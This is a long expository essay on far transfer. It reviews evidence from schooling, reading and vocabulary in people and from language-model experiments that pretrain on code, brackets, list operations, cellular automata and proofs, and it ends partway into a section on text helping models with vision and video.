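School is the largest apparent exception to the lack of far transfer. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points, depending on the study's design.

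Some of these studies use the cut-off date for starting school. If the date is 1 September, a child born on 31 August may start a year earlier than one born the next day. When both are eight, they are almost the same age, but the first has had an extra year of school. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the meta-analysis's estimates as 5.23 IQ points for an earlier start, 2.06 for extending basic education by a year, and 1.20 for a year of higher education.

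Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, for reasons that had little to do with the pupils, which created a natural experiment. Researchers compared more than 100,000 young men who took an intelligence test at about 19, when they entered military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each additional year of school raised scores by an average of 3.7 IQ points. This is persuasive evidence that school raises test scores, at least among men, and that the benefit can last for several years.

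The estimate for higher education is less certain because it comes from comparing people who had similar earlier test scores but went on to different amounts of education. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110, but one has a true ability of 113 and had a bad day, while the other has a true ability of 107 and was lucky. The more able one is more likely to go to university. If only that person goes, and both later score at their true level, a researcher who matched them on their earlier scores will wrongly attribute the six-point gap to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* found a smaller effect after allowing for this kind of error.

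Genes offer another natural experiment, since chance largely determines which variants a child inherits from each parent. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used variants associated with longer education and estimated that intelligence rises by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of education. It also found evidence that higher intelligence leads people to stay in education longer. The estimate is misleading if the variants also affect intelligence in some way other than through schooling.

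A rise in IQ may not reflect a rise in general ability, because an IQ score combines results from several kinds of task. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and test-taking skills, so pupils could gain points on several parts of an IQ test without becoming better at everything. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested this possibility in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using records of 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten other tests at about 70.

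One study compared a model in which education raised the general factor with models in which it raised scores on particular tests directly. The data fitted best when education affected some of the tests directly and did not affect the general factor. This suggests that school improves a collection of skills instead of strengthening one ability that every task uses. These gains still matter, since someone who reasons better about several subjects has gained a great deal.

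*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests two ways such gains might extend beyond what teachers explicitly cover. Knowledge may supply better strategies for remembering and reasoning, and school may simply demand more practice at both than pupils would get elsewhere. Either way, school trains pupils in many domains at once, so its benefits cannot show that any one of them is a bridge domain, though reading is the most obvious candidate.

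### Reading in identical twins

Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2014), in *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?*, studied 1,890 pairs of identical twins in England and Wales. Because the twins in each pair had the same genes and grew up in the same family, any difference in their reading at age seven must have come from something they did not share, such as a teacher or an illness, or from an error in the test.

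The researchers measured reading and intelligence at 7, 9, 10, 12 and 16. Their model used differences within each pair and had roughly this form:

later difference in intelligence = a × earlier difference in intelligence + b × earlier difference in reading

A positive b means that the twin who read better scored higher on later intelligence tests than the earlier tests had predicted. From age 12 to 16, b was 0.26, so reading differences explained about 7% of the later differences in intelligence (0.26² ≈ 0.07). After allowing for unreliable tests, Ritchie and colleagues put the figure at about 13%.

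Better reading was also associated with later gains on non-verbal tests, including puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes, so vocabulary and general knowledge cannot explain the whole association. In the main model, intelligence was linked to later reading only from age 9 to age 10.

Comparing identical twins rules out genes and a shared home as explanations, but not experiences that only one twin has. A good teacher might improve one twin's reading first and reasoning later, without the better reading causing the better reasoning. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had to use different tests at different ages, but when they repeated the analysis with teachers' ratings of reading, reading at 7 was still linked to intelligence at 10 and 12.

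If reading helped mainly by giving children access to books, those who read more should have gained more intelligence. Ritchie and colleagues estimated how much the twins read by asking them to pick out real children's authors from a list that included invented names. Scores at age 10 did not predict intelligence at 12 once the researchers controlled for reading ability. This is evidence against the simplest version of the access explanation, but recognizing authors' names is a rough measure of how much children read, and it misses most of their reading at school.

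The gains in non-verbal reasoning are harder to explain. Ritchie and colleagues speculate that children may learn to think more abstractly by imagining other worlds or taking the perspectives of characters. If so, reading would give children practice at theory of mind as well as language, but they did not test this idea.

### Literacy without school

Most people learn to read at school, which makes it hard to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found an exception among the Vai people of Liberia, who had invented their own script in the nineteenth century. Men usually learned it from a friend or relative and used it for letters and records. Some Vai instead learned Arabic to study the Qur'an, and some learned English at school, so Scribner and Cole could compare people with different kinds of literacy.

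*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that knowing the Vai script did not generally improve memory, sorting or logical reasoning. Schooling had larger effects, especially on how well people could explain their answers. Vai literacy helped with tasks that resembled the ways people used it. For example, people who wrote letters were better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it. People who had memorised the Qur'an were better at remembering a growing list of words in order.

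Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would predict this. Nobody assigned the Vai to learn one script or another, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences would usually make literacy look more beneficial than it is. The failure to find a general benefit therefore still suggests that converting marks into speech does not by itself reorganise thought.

The result is weaker evidence about what reading can do for someone with a library. There were few books in the Vai script, and no schools taught science or history in it. If literacy improves general competence mainly by giving people access to knowledge, it should have done little there, because people could learn most of what was written in the script by talking to their neighbours.

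### Vocabulary and reasoning

Children can gain from language without reading. According to mutualism, van der Maas and colleagues' theory that abilities help each other grow, a larger vocabulary should lead to faster growth in reasoning, and better reasoning to faster growth in vocabulary.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They asked them to define words and to complete patterns of shapes. The central part of their model was

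change in reasoning = β × initial reasoning + γ × initial vocabulary

with a matching equation for change in vocabulary. The coefficient β allows for the tendency of high scorers to improve less, and γ measures how strongly one ability predicts growth in the other.

In standardised units, γ was 0.20 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.14 from reasoning to vocabulary. A model with both links fitted the data much better than one in which reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse, and better than one in which changes in a single general ability drove both. Vocabulary could help reasoning because naming the parts of a puzzle makes them easier to keep in mind. Teachers may also notice pupils with large vocabularies and give them harder work.

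Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about six, seven and eight. The links were stronger in younger children, as the earlier study predicted. The link from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33 over the first interval and 0.45 over the second. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* found links of 0.13 to 0.28 between the ages of 7 and 13 in a group that included children with language disorder.

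These studies measured growth without training anyone, so they show which abilities grow together but not necessarily which abilities cause others to grow. They also have a version of the problem with the university estimates. If two people have the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, that person's reasoning score is more likely to have been low by chance, because the two abilities usually go together. It will tend to rise at the next test even if vocabulary doesn't improve reasoning.

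*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* raises this objection to the 2017 study. The 2019 study partly answers it, because adjusting for the published reliability of its tests barely changed the links it found. The dispute has continued, with *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) questioning a similar finding from 160 Chinese schoolchildren. A more convincing test would be to teach some children many new words, give others an equally engaging activity, and compare how much their reasoning improved over the next few years.

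### Transfer or access

Schooling raises test scores by teaching many things directly, and some of what it teaches probably carries over to tasks that share the same knowledge or methods. These two effects can explain the evidence without a more general kind of transfer. The Scottish results suggest gains on particular tests, and the trials of chess, music and memory training found no evidence that mental effort improves unrelated abilities.

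Reading is more likely to be a bridge domain, most plausibly because it gives access to other subjects. The Vai results fit this explanation, because literacy had narrow effects where there was little to read. The twin study is also consistent with reading improving reasoning directly, but its test of how much the children read was too crude to distinguish this from the effect of access to other subjects.

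If a skill helps mainly by giving access to other knowledge, the usual training trial measures the benefit too early. Someone who has just learned to read may do no better on a chemistry test than someone who can't read, but will do better after both have spent a year with a chemistry textbook.

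## Experiments that change what a language model is trained on

Researchers can choose every token a language model is trained on, which they can't do with everything a child hears and reads over ten years. They can train two models that differ only in their data and then give both the same tests. This avoids many of the problems with studies of schooling and reading, where family background, a teacher's enthusiasm or students' expectations of doing well can also affect the results.

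Researchers using this design still have to choose whether to add new data or replace some of the old. Suppose one model trains on ten billion tokens of text and another trains on the same text plus two billion tokens of computer code. If the second model reasons better, the cause may be the code or just the extra training. The researchers could instead replace two billion tokens of text with code, but then the second model trains on less text. Adding code tests whether it helps at all, while replacing text tests whether code helps more than the text it displaces. Models also start from random parameters, so two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, which is why careful researchers train several on each dataset.

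Many of these studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty in nats. A model with a perplexity of 14 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. When perplexity falls by 6%, the average penalty falls by about 0.06 nats. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but researchers need other tests to find out what the model can do with that improvement.

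### Code

Training on code seems likely to help with other skills because programs depend on exact relations between distant parts. A program may set a variable on line 3, change it on line 20 and use it on line 40. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) reported that adding code to pretraining improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8%. This gain is relative, so a score of 50% might rise to 54%.

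Petty and colleagues (2024) varied the share of code in pretraining data, either by replacing some of the text with code or by adding code to the text. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that required a structured answer, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula. But it could make models worse at tasks that depended on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower skill, keeping track of things as they change. They gave models short descriptions of boxes and their contents, followed by a series of changes, and asked what each box contained at the end. Models with extra training on code generally did better than the models they were built from, while extra training on mathematics did not help consistently. This makes sense if following a program gives practice at tracking changes. However, Kim and colleagues used models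 that other developers had trained, so they had less control over how the models differed.

More recently, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which features of code are useful in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned separate copies of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming problems with solutions in ten programming languages, on 120,000 questions and answers without code, or on an equal mixture of the two. The copies trained on code or the mixture generally had the best or competitive scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

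The researchers then damaged the code in different ways and repeated the training. Removing all the spaces and line breaks hides a program's structure, because indentation helps show which instructions belong together. Renaming a variable from "counter" to "var_4" keeps the structure but removes a clue to what the variable means. Across 3,331 experiments, models generally performed worse when the structure was damaged than when the meaning was, especially on mathematics and programming. Informal outlines of programs and flowcharts could work as well as real code. Even code with absurd or misleading comments remained competitive.

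These results suggest that models benefit more from how code organises steps than from its exact syntax. But the models had finished pretraining, so fine-tuning may have elicited abilities they already had. The problems with and without code also came from different collections, which may have differed in difficulty or subject.

*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports that gains from fine-tuning on code vary considerably between models and tests, and depend strongly on the code's structural complexity. Code also contains a lot of subject matter, including English comments and solutions to real problems, so it is hard to isolate the benefit of structure.

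### Brackets and sentences

Researchers can separate structure from subject matter by training a model first on symbols that mean nothing. Hu, Petty and colleagues did this in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) with formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules. In one of these languages, brackets must close in the reverse of the order they opened, so "([()])" is allowed but "([)]" is not.

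Some sentences require the same kind of memory:

> The dogs that the farmer whom the thieves fear owns bark.

In the sentence "The dogs that the farmer that the thieves fear owns bark," the thieves fear the farmer, the farmer owns the dogs, and the dogs bark. If each opening bracket stands for a noun and its closing bracket for that noun's verb, with round brackets for plurals and square brackets for singulars, the sentence has the structure "([()])".

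| Next words | Bracket | Nouns still waiting for their verbs |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs | ( | dogs |
| that the farmer | [ | dogs, farmer |
| whom the thieves | ( | dogs, farmer, thieves |
| fear | ) | dogs, farmer |
| owns | ] | dogs |
| bark | ) | none |

After "fear", a model must predict either "own" or "owns". The nearest noun, "thieves", wrongly suggests "own". To predict "owns" for the right reason, the model has to track that "farmer" still needs a verb. In the bracket string, it has to track that the square bracket is still open. If it has information that a bracket is about to close but not which kind, its best prediction gives each kind a probability of one half, for a penalty of 0.69 nats.

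A model learns nothing about dogs or farmers from the brackets. Few sentences are as deeply nested as this one, which many people would have to read twice, but understanding "The dogs that the farmer owns bark" requires the same memory in a simpler form.

### A head start from brackets

Hu and colleagues trained models on a formal language before pretraining them on web text. They tried four languages. The first used one kind of bracket, the second nested many kinds, and the third allowed different kinds to cross, as in "([{])}". Crossing brackets resemble Swiss German constructions in which several nouns come first and their verbs follow in the same order. The fourth language consisted of sequences followed by exact copies, such as "123123".

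The first tests used models with 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens of text. Training first on any of the three bracket languages lowered the final loss, and crossing brackets helped most. Training first on copying or random strings raised the loss, so the benefit did not come merely from having trained on something beforehand. The two languages with many kinds of bracket also helped more than training first on additional web text.

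Hu and colleagues tested whether the models had learned only which symbols tend to appear near one another. They generated strings that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples in the crossing-bracket language but didn't follow its rule. These strings worked less well than the crossing-bracket language itself, though matching pairs worked better than matching single symbols, and matching triples worked better still.

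Crossing brackets helped more than nested ones, even though nested brackets are closer to most English grammar. Hu and colleagues argue that a useful first language must contain nested structure but also be easy for the model to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. A model can check crossing brackets by counting how many of each kind are open. With strictly nested brackets, it also has to keep track of their order, which is harder for this kind of network.

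In a larger test, a model with one billion parameters trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets and then on text. It took 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the final loss of a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone, a saving of 33%. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

For the smaller models, about 500 training steps on crossing brackets worked best, and longer training on them reduced the benefit. Training on the brackets improved average accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but lowered it on some types of sentence.

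### Lists, moving patterns and proofs

Training on tasks without brackets also helps. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple operations on lists of symbols. One task was to remove repetitions from a list, so that "1 2 2" became "1 2". Other tasks were to sort a list or combine two lists.

With a little training on list operations, models with about 124 million parameters reached their usual loss using 55% as much web text, 67% as much documented code, or 86% as much text about mathematics problems. The web-text and code models were trained on only 2.1 million tokens of list operations, and the mathematics model on 10.4 million. The full web-text, code and mathematics datasets contained between 655 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

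Jiang and colleagues also tested what very small models learned from different first tasks. In one test, a model was given 30 pairs of symbols and had to name the symbol paired with a particular one. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from 11% to 98%, probably because both tasks require the model to look back for a matching symbol. Other first tasks helped more with addition or sorting. When the researchers shuffled the symbols in the first training data, which kept their frequencies but destroyed their order, performance fell to roughly the level of models with no such training.

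*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) trained models on cellular automata, which are patterns that change over time. Each was a 12-by-12 grid of cells with ten possible states. A cell changed according to its own state and those of its neighbours, and a small neural network with random parameters set the rule for each sequence. Almost every sequence had a different rule, so a model could not memorise the answers. It had to infer the rule from the earlier grids and use it to predict the next one.

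Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before ordinary pretraining. This lowered perplexity on web text from 14.66 to 13.82 in models with 1.6 billion parameters. Starting instead with brackets gave 14.36, and the same number of tokens from another collection of web text gave 14.69. The patterns also lowered perplexity on code and mathematics. They worked better than an initial 1.6 billion tokens of text, almost ten times as much data.

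This does not mean that moving patterns are better training material than text, because every model went on to train on billions of tokens of text, and the models that began with text had only started this training earlier. The patterns may have provided practice that text provides more slowly. Lee and colleagues suggest that models trained on text first learn local regularities, such as which words commonly occur together, while the patterns require them to infer a rule from the start.

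The best patterns were somewhere between completely regular and random. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar result in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They trained models on simpler automata, then tested them on abstract puzzles and predicting chess moves. Rules that produced uniform or repetitive patterns led to worse results, and highly chaotic rules often did too. Rules in between worked best. This fits Finzi and colleagues' finding that complex but partly predictable patterns contain the most structure a limited learner can absorb.

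Lee and colleagues found that the best level of complexity also depends on the target domain. They measured complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink the data. Code shrank to about 32% of its original size, and models learning code benefited most from patterns that shrank to 30–40%. Web text shrank only to 60–70%, and models learning it did best with patterns that stayed above 50%. If this holds more widely, no single set of patterns would be the best preparation for every domain.

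In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal proofs, which come closer to the structure of language. A proof might begin with "if P then Q" and "P", and the model would have to supply "Q". Other proofs used variables and logical symbols for words such as "all" and "some". The researchers generated 2.5 billion tokens of proofs from 247 rules, trained a 254-million-parameter model on them, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with a model trained only on the text and with models trained first on brackets or list operations.

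By the end, the advantage in prediction was tiny. Perplexity was 11.07 after starting with proofs or brackets, 11.09 after list operations, and 11.18 with text alone. But the differences were much larger on 17 tests of skills such as changing the forms of words, manipulating strings and understanding short passages. The model that started with proofs averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for brackets, 77.3% for text alone and 76.8% for list operations.

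Cheng and colleagues completed only one full training run of each kind, so some of the difference in these test results may be luck. They also kept only tests on which at least one model with special first training had reached 80%. This favours those models, because it excludes any test on which only the text-only model did well. They report that starting with proofs achieved an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text. However, the text-only model finished at 77.3%, so that figure cannot be the gap between the points at which the two models passed 80%, unless the text-only model passed 80% and its score later fell.

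### Which layers carry the benefit

These models are transformers, a type of neural network with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers let the model use information from earlier tokens, such as an open bracket that needs closing. Each attention layer has several parts, called heads, which can pick out different information. The other layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each position separately. Researchers often associate MLPs with stored facts, although the division is not strict.

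Researchers can test which layers carry a benefit by keeping one kind of layer's parameters from the first stage of training, resetting the rest to random values, and then training the whole model on the new task. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, taught very small models to copy sequences, then trained them on the test with 30 pairs of symbols. Models that kept only their attention layers from the copying stage scored 99%, while models that kept everything averaged 19%. Apparently, the attention layers had learned a useful way of looking back at earlier symbols, but what other parts of the model had learned interfered with the new task.

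The results for full-sized tasks are less consistent. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers provided most of the benefit when the target was code without comments. For ordinary text, keeping only the MLPs worked best. The model then needed 42% as much web text to reach its usual loss, compared with 55% when it kept both kinds of layer. Keeping both worked best for documented code and written mathematics problems.

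Lee and colleagues found that attention mattered most for both text and code. Keeping the MLPs made models worse at learning web text, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues had found. This may be because the models were first trained on different tasks. Learning the regularities of moving grids may do little to help an MLP model English, while learning to process lists may help more. The studies also used different models and amounts of data, so nobody can yet say that one kind of layer is always responsible for transfer.

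Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models reuse what they learned. They trained a model on brackets and identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for that task. They then trained the whole model on text and switched off the other half of the heads. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with the heads that had mattered most for brackets than with the other half or with random selections of the same size. It still did worse than the complete model, which had come to use other heads for language too.

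Lee and colleagues looked for a mechanism called an induction head. If "Mr Ames" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier "Mr" and helps predict "Ames". A model trained on moving patterns had 22 times as many heads that could find such matches as an untrained model. The comparison shows that models can acquire the mechanism without any text, but not that they need the patterns, since models also learn it from text.

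Some of the gains may come from the size of the network's parameters rather than from anything useful it has learned. Training changes these sizes, and suitable ones can make later learning easier. Shinnick and colleagues tested this by shuffling the trained parameters within each layer, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Shuffling removed most of the benefit for looking up symbols and for addition, but some remained for sorting and predicting text. Lee and colleagues found that training on their patterns worked better than setting the initial parameters to resemble those of trained models. Better starting values may therefore explain part of the benefit for text, but probably not all of it.

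These results are good evidence that models can transfer mechanisms without transferring knowledge. The initial training data contained no facts about the world, and the researchers usually discarded what the models had learned about individual symbols before training them on text. Containment and access cannot explain the gains, because bracket strings contain no English and give a model no access to other information. The results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice at one task improves another through elements the two share, and they show that tasks can share such elements even when they look completely different.

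### Whether the head start lasts

A model that begins with useful mechanisms may learn faster without ending up much better, since other models may acquire the same mechanisms from text. If so, the benefit should shrink as models train on more text. The table compares the largest or longest runs in four studies. The final column shows how much training data the first stage saved a model in reaching the same loss.

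| First training data | Parameters | Text tokens | Text tokens per parameter | Reduction in perplexity | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets (Hu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.6 | – | 33% |
| Lists (Jiang and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion | 5 | 5% | about a third |
| Moving patterns (Lee and colleagues) | 3 billion | 98 billion | 33 | 6% | about 38% |
| Proofs (Cheng and colleagues) | 254 million | 100 billion | about 390 | 1% | roughly 10% (estimate) |

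The last estimate uses Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law for text. After 100 billion tokens, the part of the loss that more data could remove, (D₀/D)^β, is about 0.30 nats. Starting with proofs lowered the loss by about 0.01 nats, and by this law, a model would need about 12% more text for the same reduction. The estimate is approximate because Cheng and colleagues used different text and a different model.

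The benefit persisted in larger models, shrinking in some cases and growing in others. With moving patterns, the reduction in perplexity fell from 8.6% to 5.8% on one collection of web text as models grew from 400 million to 3 billion parameters. On another collection, it rose from 4% to 6% between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. When Jiang and colleagues used larger models and more data with list operations, the reduction rose from 3% to 5% for text but fell from 7% to 3% for code.

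The amount of text per parameter may matter more. Lee and colleagues' largest model and Cheng and colleagues' model were trained on about the same amount of educational web text, but Cheng and colleagues' model was less than a tenth of the size, so it had much more text per parameter. Its head start had almost vanished by the usual measure of prediction. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, so Cheng and colleagues' result may be a better guide to what would happen in a commercial model. However, the two studies also used different first training data, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

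What a model is trained on first can have lasting effects that do not show up in its perplexity. When Cheng and colleagues removed 40% of the weights from their models, average accuracy on the 17 tests fell by 14% in the model trained first on proofs and by 25% in the one trained only on text. Starting with proofs therefore seems to have changed how the model organised what it learned, even after 100 billion tokens of text. This result also comes from a single full run of each kind.

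The effects on broader tests have been modest. Lee and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Models trained on moving patterns before text solved 37.9% of the problems at least once, compared with 36.6% for models trained only on text. With one attempt, the figures were 4.4% and 3.8%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, training on patterns first raised the score from 25.9% to 36.5% when models had four attempts. It made no clear difference when they had one, which suggests that the models became more likely to produce a correct answer at some point without becoming more reliable.

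Jiang and colleagues also found small gains. Training first on list operations raised accuracy from 37.3% to 38.2% on simple science questions and from 27.6% to 28.3% on choosing a sensible ending to a description. Guessing would get about 25% on either test. The models were too weak to show whether the first training would help with difficult reasoning, and slightly higher scores on these tests fall far short of general competence.

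### How much of text's advantage is structure

If meaningless data can prepare a model for text, code and mathematics, part of what text teaches must come from its structure rather than its subject matter. The largest saving in these studies is 58% of the text, in a small model by Jiang and colleagues that kept only its MLPs from the first stage. In the larger runs, the savings appear to be about a third when text is limited, and perhaps a tenth when a small model has plenty.

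Models usually learn much less late in a training run than at the beginning, so a large saving in data can represent little additional learning. In Lee and colleagues' largest run, saving 38% of the data corresponded to only a 6% reduction in perplexity, or about 0.06 nats per token. These savings therefore do not imply that structure accounts for a third of what models learn from text.

Structure could also matter more than these figures suggest. Brackets and moving patterns contain only a few of the relations found in language, and a model trained on text alone can learn many of those relations anyway. The experiments therefore measure how much a model gains by learning some of them beforehand, not how badly it would do if it never learned them.

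A more direct test would change the text itself. Researchers could replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words while keeping the grammar, or keep the words but disrupt the grammar. They could then compare the abilities each model acquired. A model trained on the first version might learn to keep track of who did what to whom, but it could not learn that penicillin kills bacteria. Petty and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit for code, since models trained on more of it could become better at structured tasks while losing knowledge of the world.

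## Whether training on text helps with images, sound, video and action

Training on brackets or moving patterns can prepare a model for text. If text is a bridge domain, training on it should also prepare a model for data other than text, such as pictures, speech or the movements of a robot. Researchers have claimed several times since 2021 that it does. These claims are hard to test because training on text changes a model in ways that may be unrelated to language, and because many vision tests use written questions.

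### Early claims and later checks

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu and colleagues froze GPT-2's attention layers and MLPs, so that further training could not change them. They trained only a few small parts, mainly the ones that feed data in and read answers out. The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on the new tasks, which included recognising pictures and classifying proteins. It looked as though what GPT-2 had learned from text would work on almost any data.

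Rothermel and colleagues (2021) traced this result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that suits a mostly frozen model may be bad for a model trained from scratch. Once they tuned the rate separately for each model, the frozen models lost their advantage. Starting from GPT-2 still matched or beat starting from random parameters, but only when training could change the whole model.

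A similar thing happened with control. Reid and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on recordings of video games and simulated robots learned faster and often scored higher if they had first trained on Wikipedia. This gain did not require language, although it had seemed a striking case of far transfer because Wikipedia contains little about moving a simulated leg. Wang and colleagues (2024) matched it by starting with sequences of random symbols. The gain may have come from better starting values for the parameters.

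In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of pictures and recorded speech. They gave it each piece as a string of symbols and used its predictions to do the compression. The pictures shrank to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Chinchilla had no extra training for this, so it must have picked up the regularities of each piece while processing it.

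That transfer is real but limited. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a model can predict them well without recognising anything in the picture. The compressed sizes also leave out the model itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes. When much smaller transformers trained on text were used to compress the pictures and speech, the files got larger, so training on text was not enough without scale.

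Tan and colleagues (2024) took three systems that used language models to forecast things like electricity demand, and removed the language model or replaced it with a single basic layer. In most cases the forecasts were as good or better.

### What text teaches a model about pictures

More recent studies control the text itself. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained over a hundred language models, most with 3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens of text. They then connected each one to a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers. They trained the models further on captions and questions about pictures, then gave them 16 visual tests.

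In one experiment, 16 models were each trained on a single kind of text. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or subjects full of visual description, such as art and food, did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles. A model trained on ordinary web pages did best at general recognition and at reading words and charts in pictures.

The researchers then varied the mixture of training text. Visual scores rose as the share of code, mathematics and science increased, up to about 75% of the text. Text describing objects, colours and positions helped at first, but adding more soon made no difference. Reasoning text helped with all three vision encoders they tried, whereas perception scores followed a different pattern with each encoder. Perception scores also fell the most when the researchers removed perception questions from the final training.

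Han and colleagues conclude that a model learns to reason about pictures mostly from text, and to perceive them mostly from the encoder and the later training. This is plausible. To count the chairs to the left of a table, a model needs the encoder to pick out the chairs, but comparing positions and counting are much the same in a picture as in a paragraph. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, these are elements that reasoning about pictures shares with reasoning about text.

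The effects were small, though. Average visual scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across 24 mixtures of text, and the researchers used a single random seed, so some of the differences may be luck. They also asked models to explain their answers and had another model judge the explanations. Raising code reasoning from none of the text to all of it increased the proportion of explanations judged sound from 4.5% to only 9.5%.

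A larger test by Han and colleagues complicates the conclusion further. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Reasoning text made up about 33% of one mixture and 52% of the other.

| Visual tests | 33% reasoning text | 52% reasoning text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recognition | 46.9 | 49.6 | 2.7 |
| Reading words and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Science and mathematics with pictures | 28.4 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
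| Counting, space and puzzles | 46.3 | 46.6 | 0.3 |
| All 16 tests | 37.3 | 38.6 | 1.3 |

The largest gains were in perception, where reasoning text should have mattered least. The second model was also better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.49 against 8.72, so it may simply have been a better model overall. The study supports the claim that text helps with vision more strongly than it supports the division between reasoning and perception.

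### Training on text and vision together

In these experiments the models always learned language first. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, instead trained single networks from random parameters to both predict the next token of text and recover pictures from noise. The largest comparison used 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with another 520 billion tokens of video, captioned pictures and similar data.

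Adding video hardly affected how well the models predicted text. They did slightly better on web pages like those in the training data and slightly worse on a different collection of writing. Adding captioned pictures hurt text prediction slightly more, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the captions being unlike ordinary prose. In smaller runs with a fixed amount of visual data, adding text consistently improved the pictures that models generated.

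We would expect that asymmetry if text were the better bridge domain, but the tests may exaggerate it. The picture test checks whether an image matches a written request, so a model could score higher by understanding the request better, as Tong and colleagues point out. Predicting web pages is also a poor test of what a model has learned from seeing, because few sentences depend on visual details such as what a mug looks like from behind.

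Language also influenced the visual data, because by default the networks received pictures through SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. When the researchers used raw pixels instead, the models still predicted text about as well as models trained on text alone, but they generated worse pictures.

A navigation task gives text less of a built-in advantage. It requires a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action:

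next state = f(current state, action)

Here the model predicted what a robot's camera would show next, given a movement and four frames from the camera. To plan a route, a program sampled 120 sequences of eight movements and found those whose predicted final view most resembled a picture of the goal.

Tong and colleagues added 50 billion tokens of various kinds of data to 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Video, captioned pictures and plain text all helped more than extra navigation data, and video helped most. In another experiment, models trained on only 1% navigation data did nearly as well as models trained on a much larger share. Text can apparently improve a model's predictions about physical space, but some of that benefit may come from the format. The researchers wrote the movements as strings of digits, which a model trained on a lot of text has already practiced predicting.

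Vision may also have done poorly because it needs more data. For a computing budget C, Tong and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters N and training tokens D grow as follows:

- for text, N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53
- for vision, N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

Dividing the exponents shows how fast the data a model needs, D, grows with its number of parameters, N. For text, D grows as N^(0.53/0.47), or N^1.13, and for vision as N^(0.63/0.37), or N^1.70. The ratio of visual data to text should therefore grow as about N^0.57. It would be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with one billion, and 51 times as high for one with a trillion. These are long extrapolations, and networks that use only a few of their parameters for each token narrowed the gap. But they are a reason for caution about comparisons that give text and video the same number of tokens.

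### Video models as generalists

The best case that video could rival language as a route to general intelligence comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Veo 3, a Google model that turns a picture and a written instruction into an eight-second video. In one test, the model is given a picture of a maze and told to move the red circle to the green one. It produces a video of the circle moving, and the researchers check whether the circle went through a wall.

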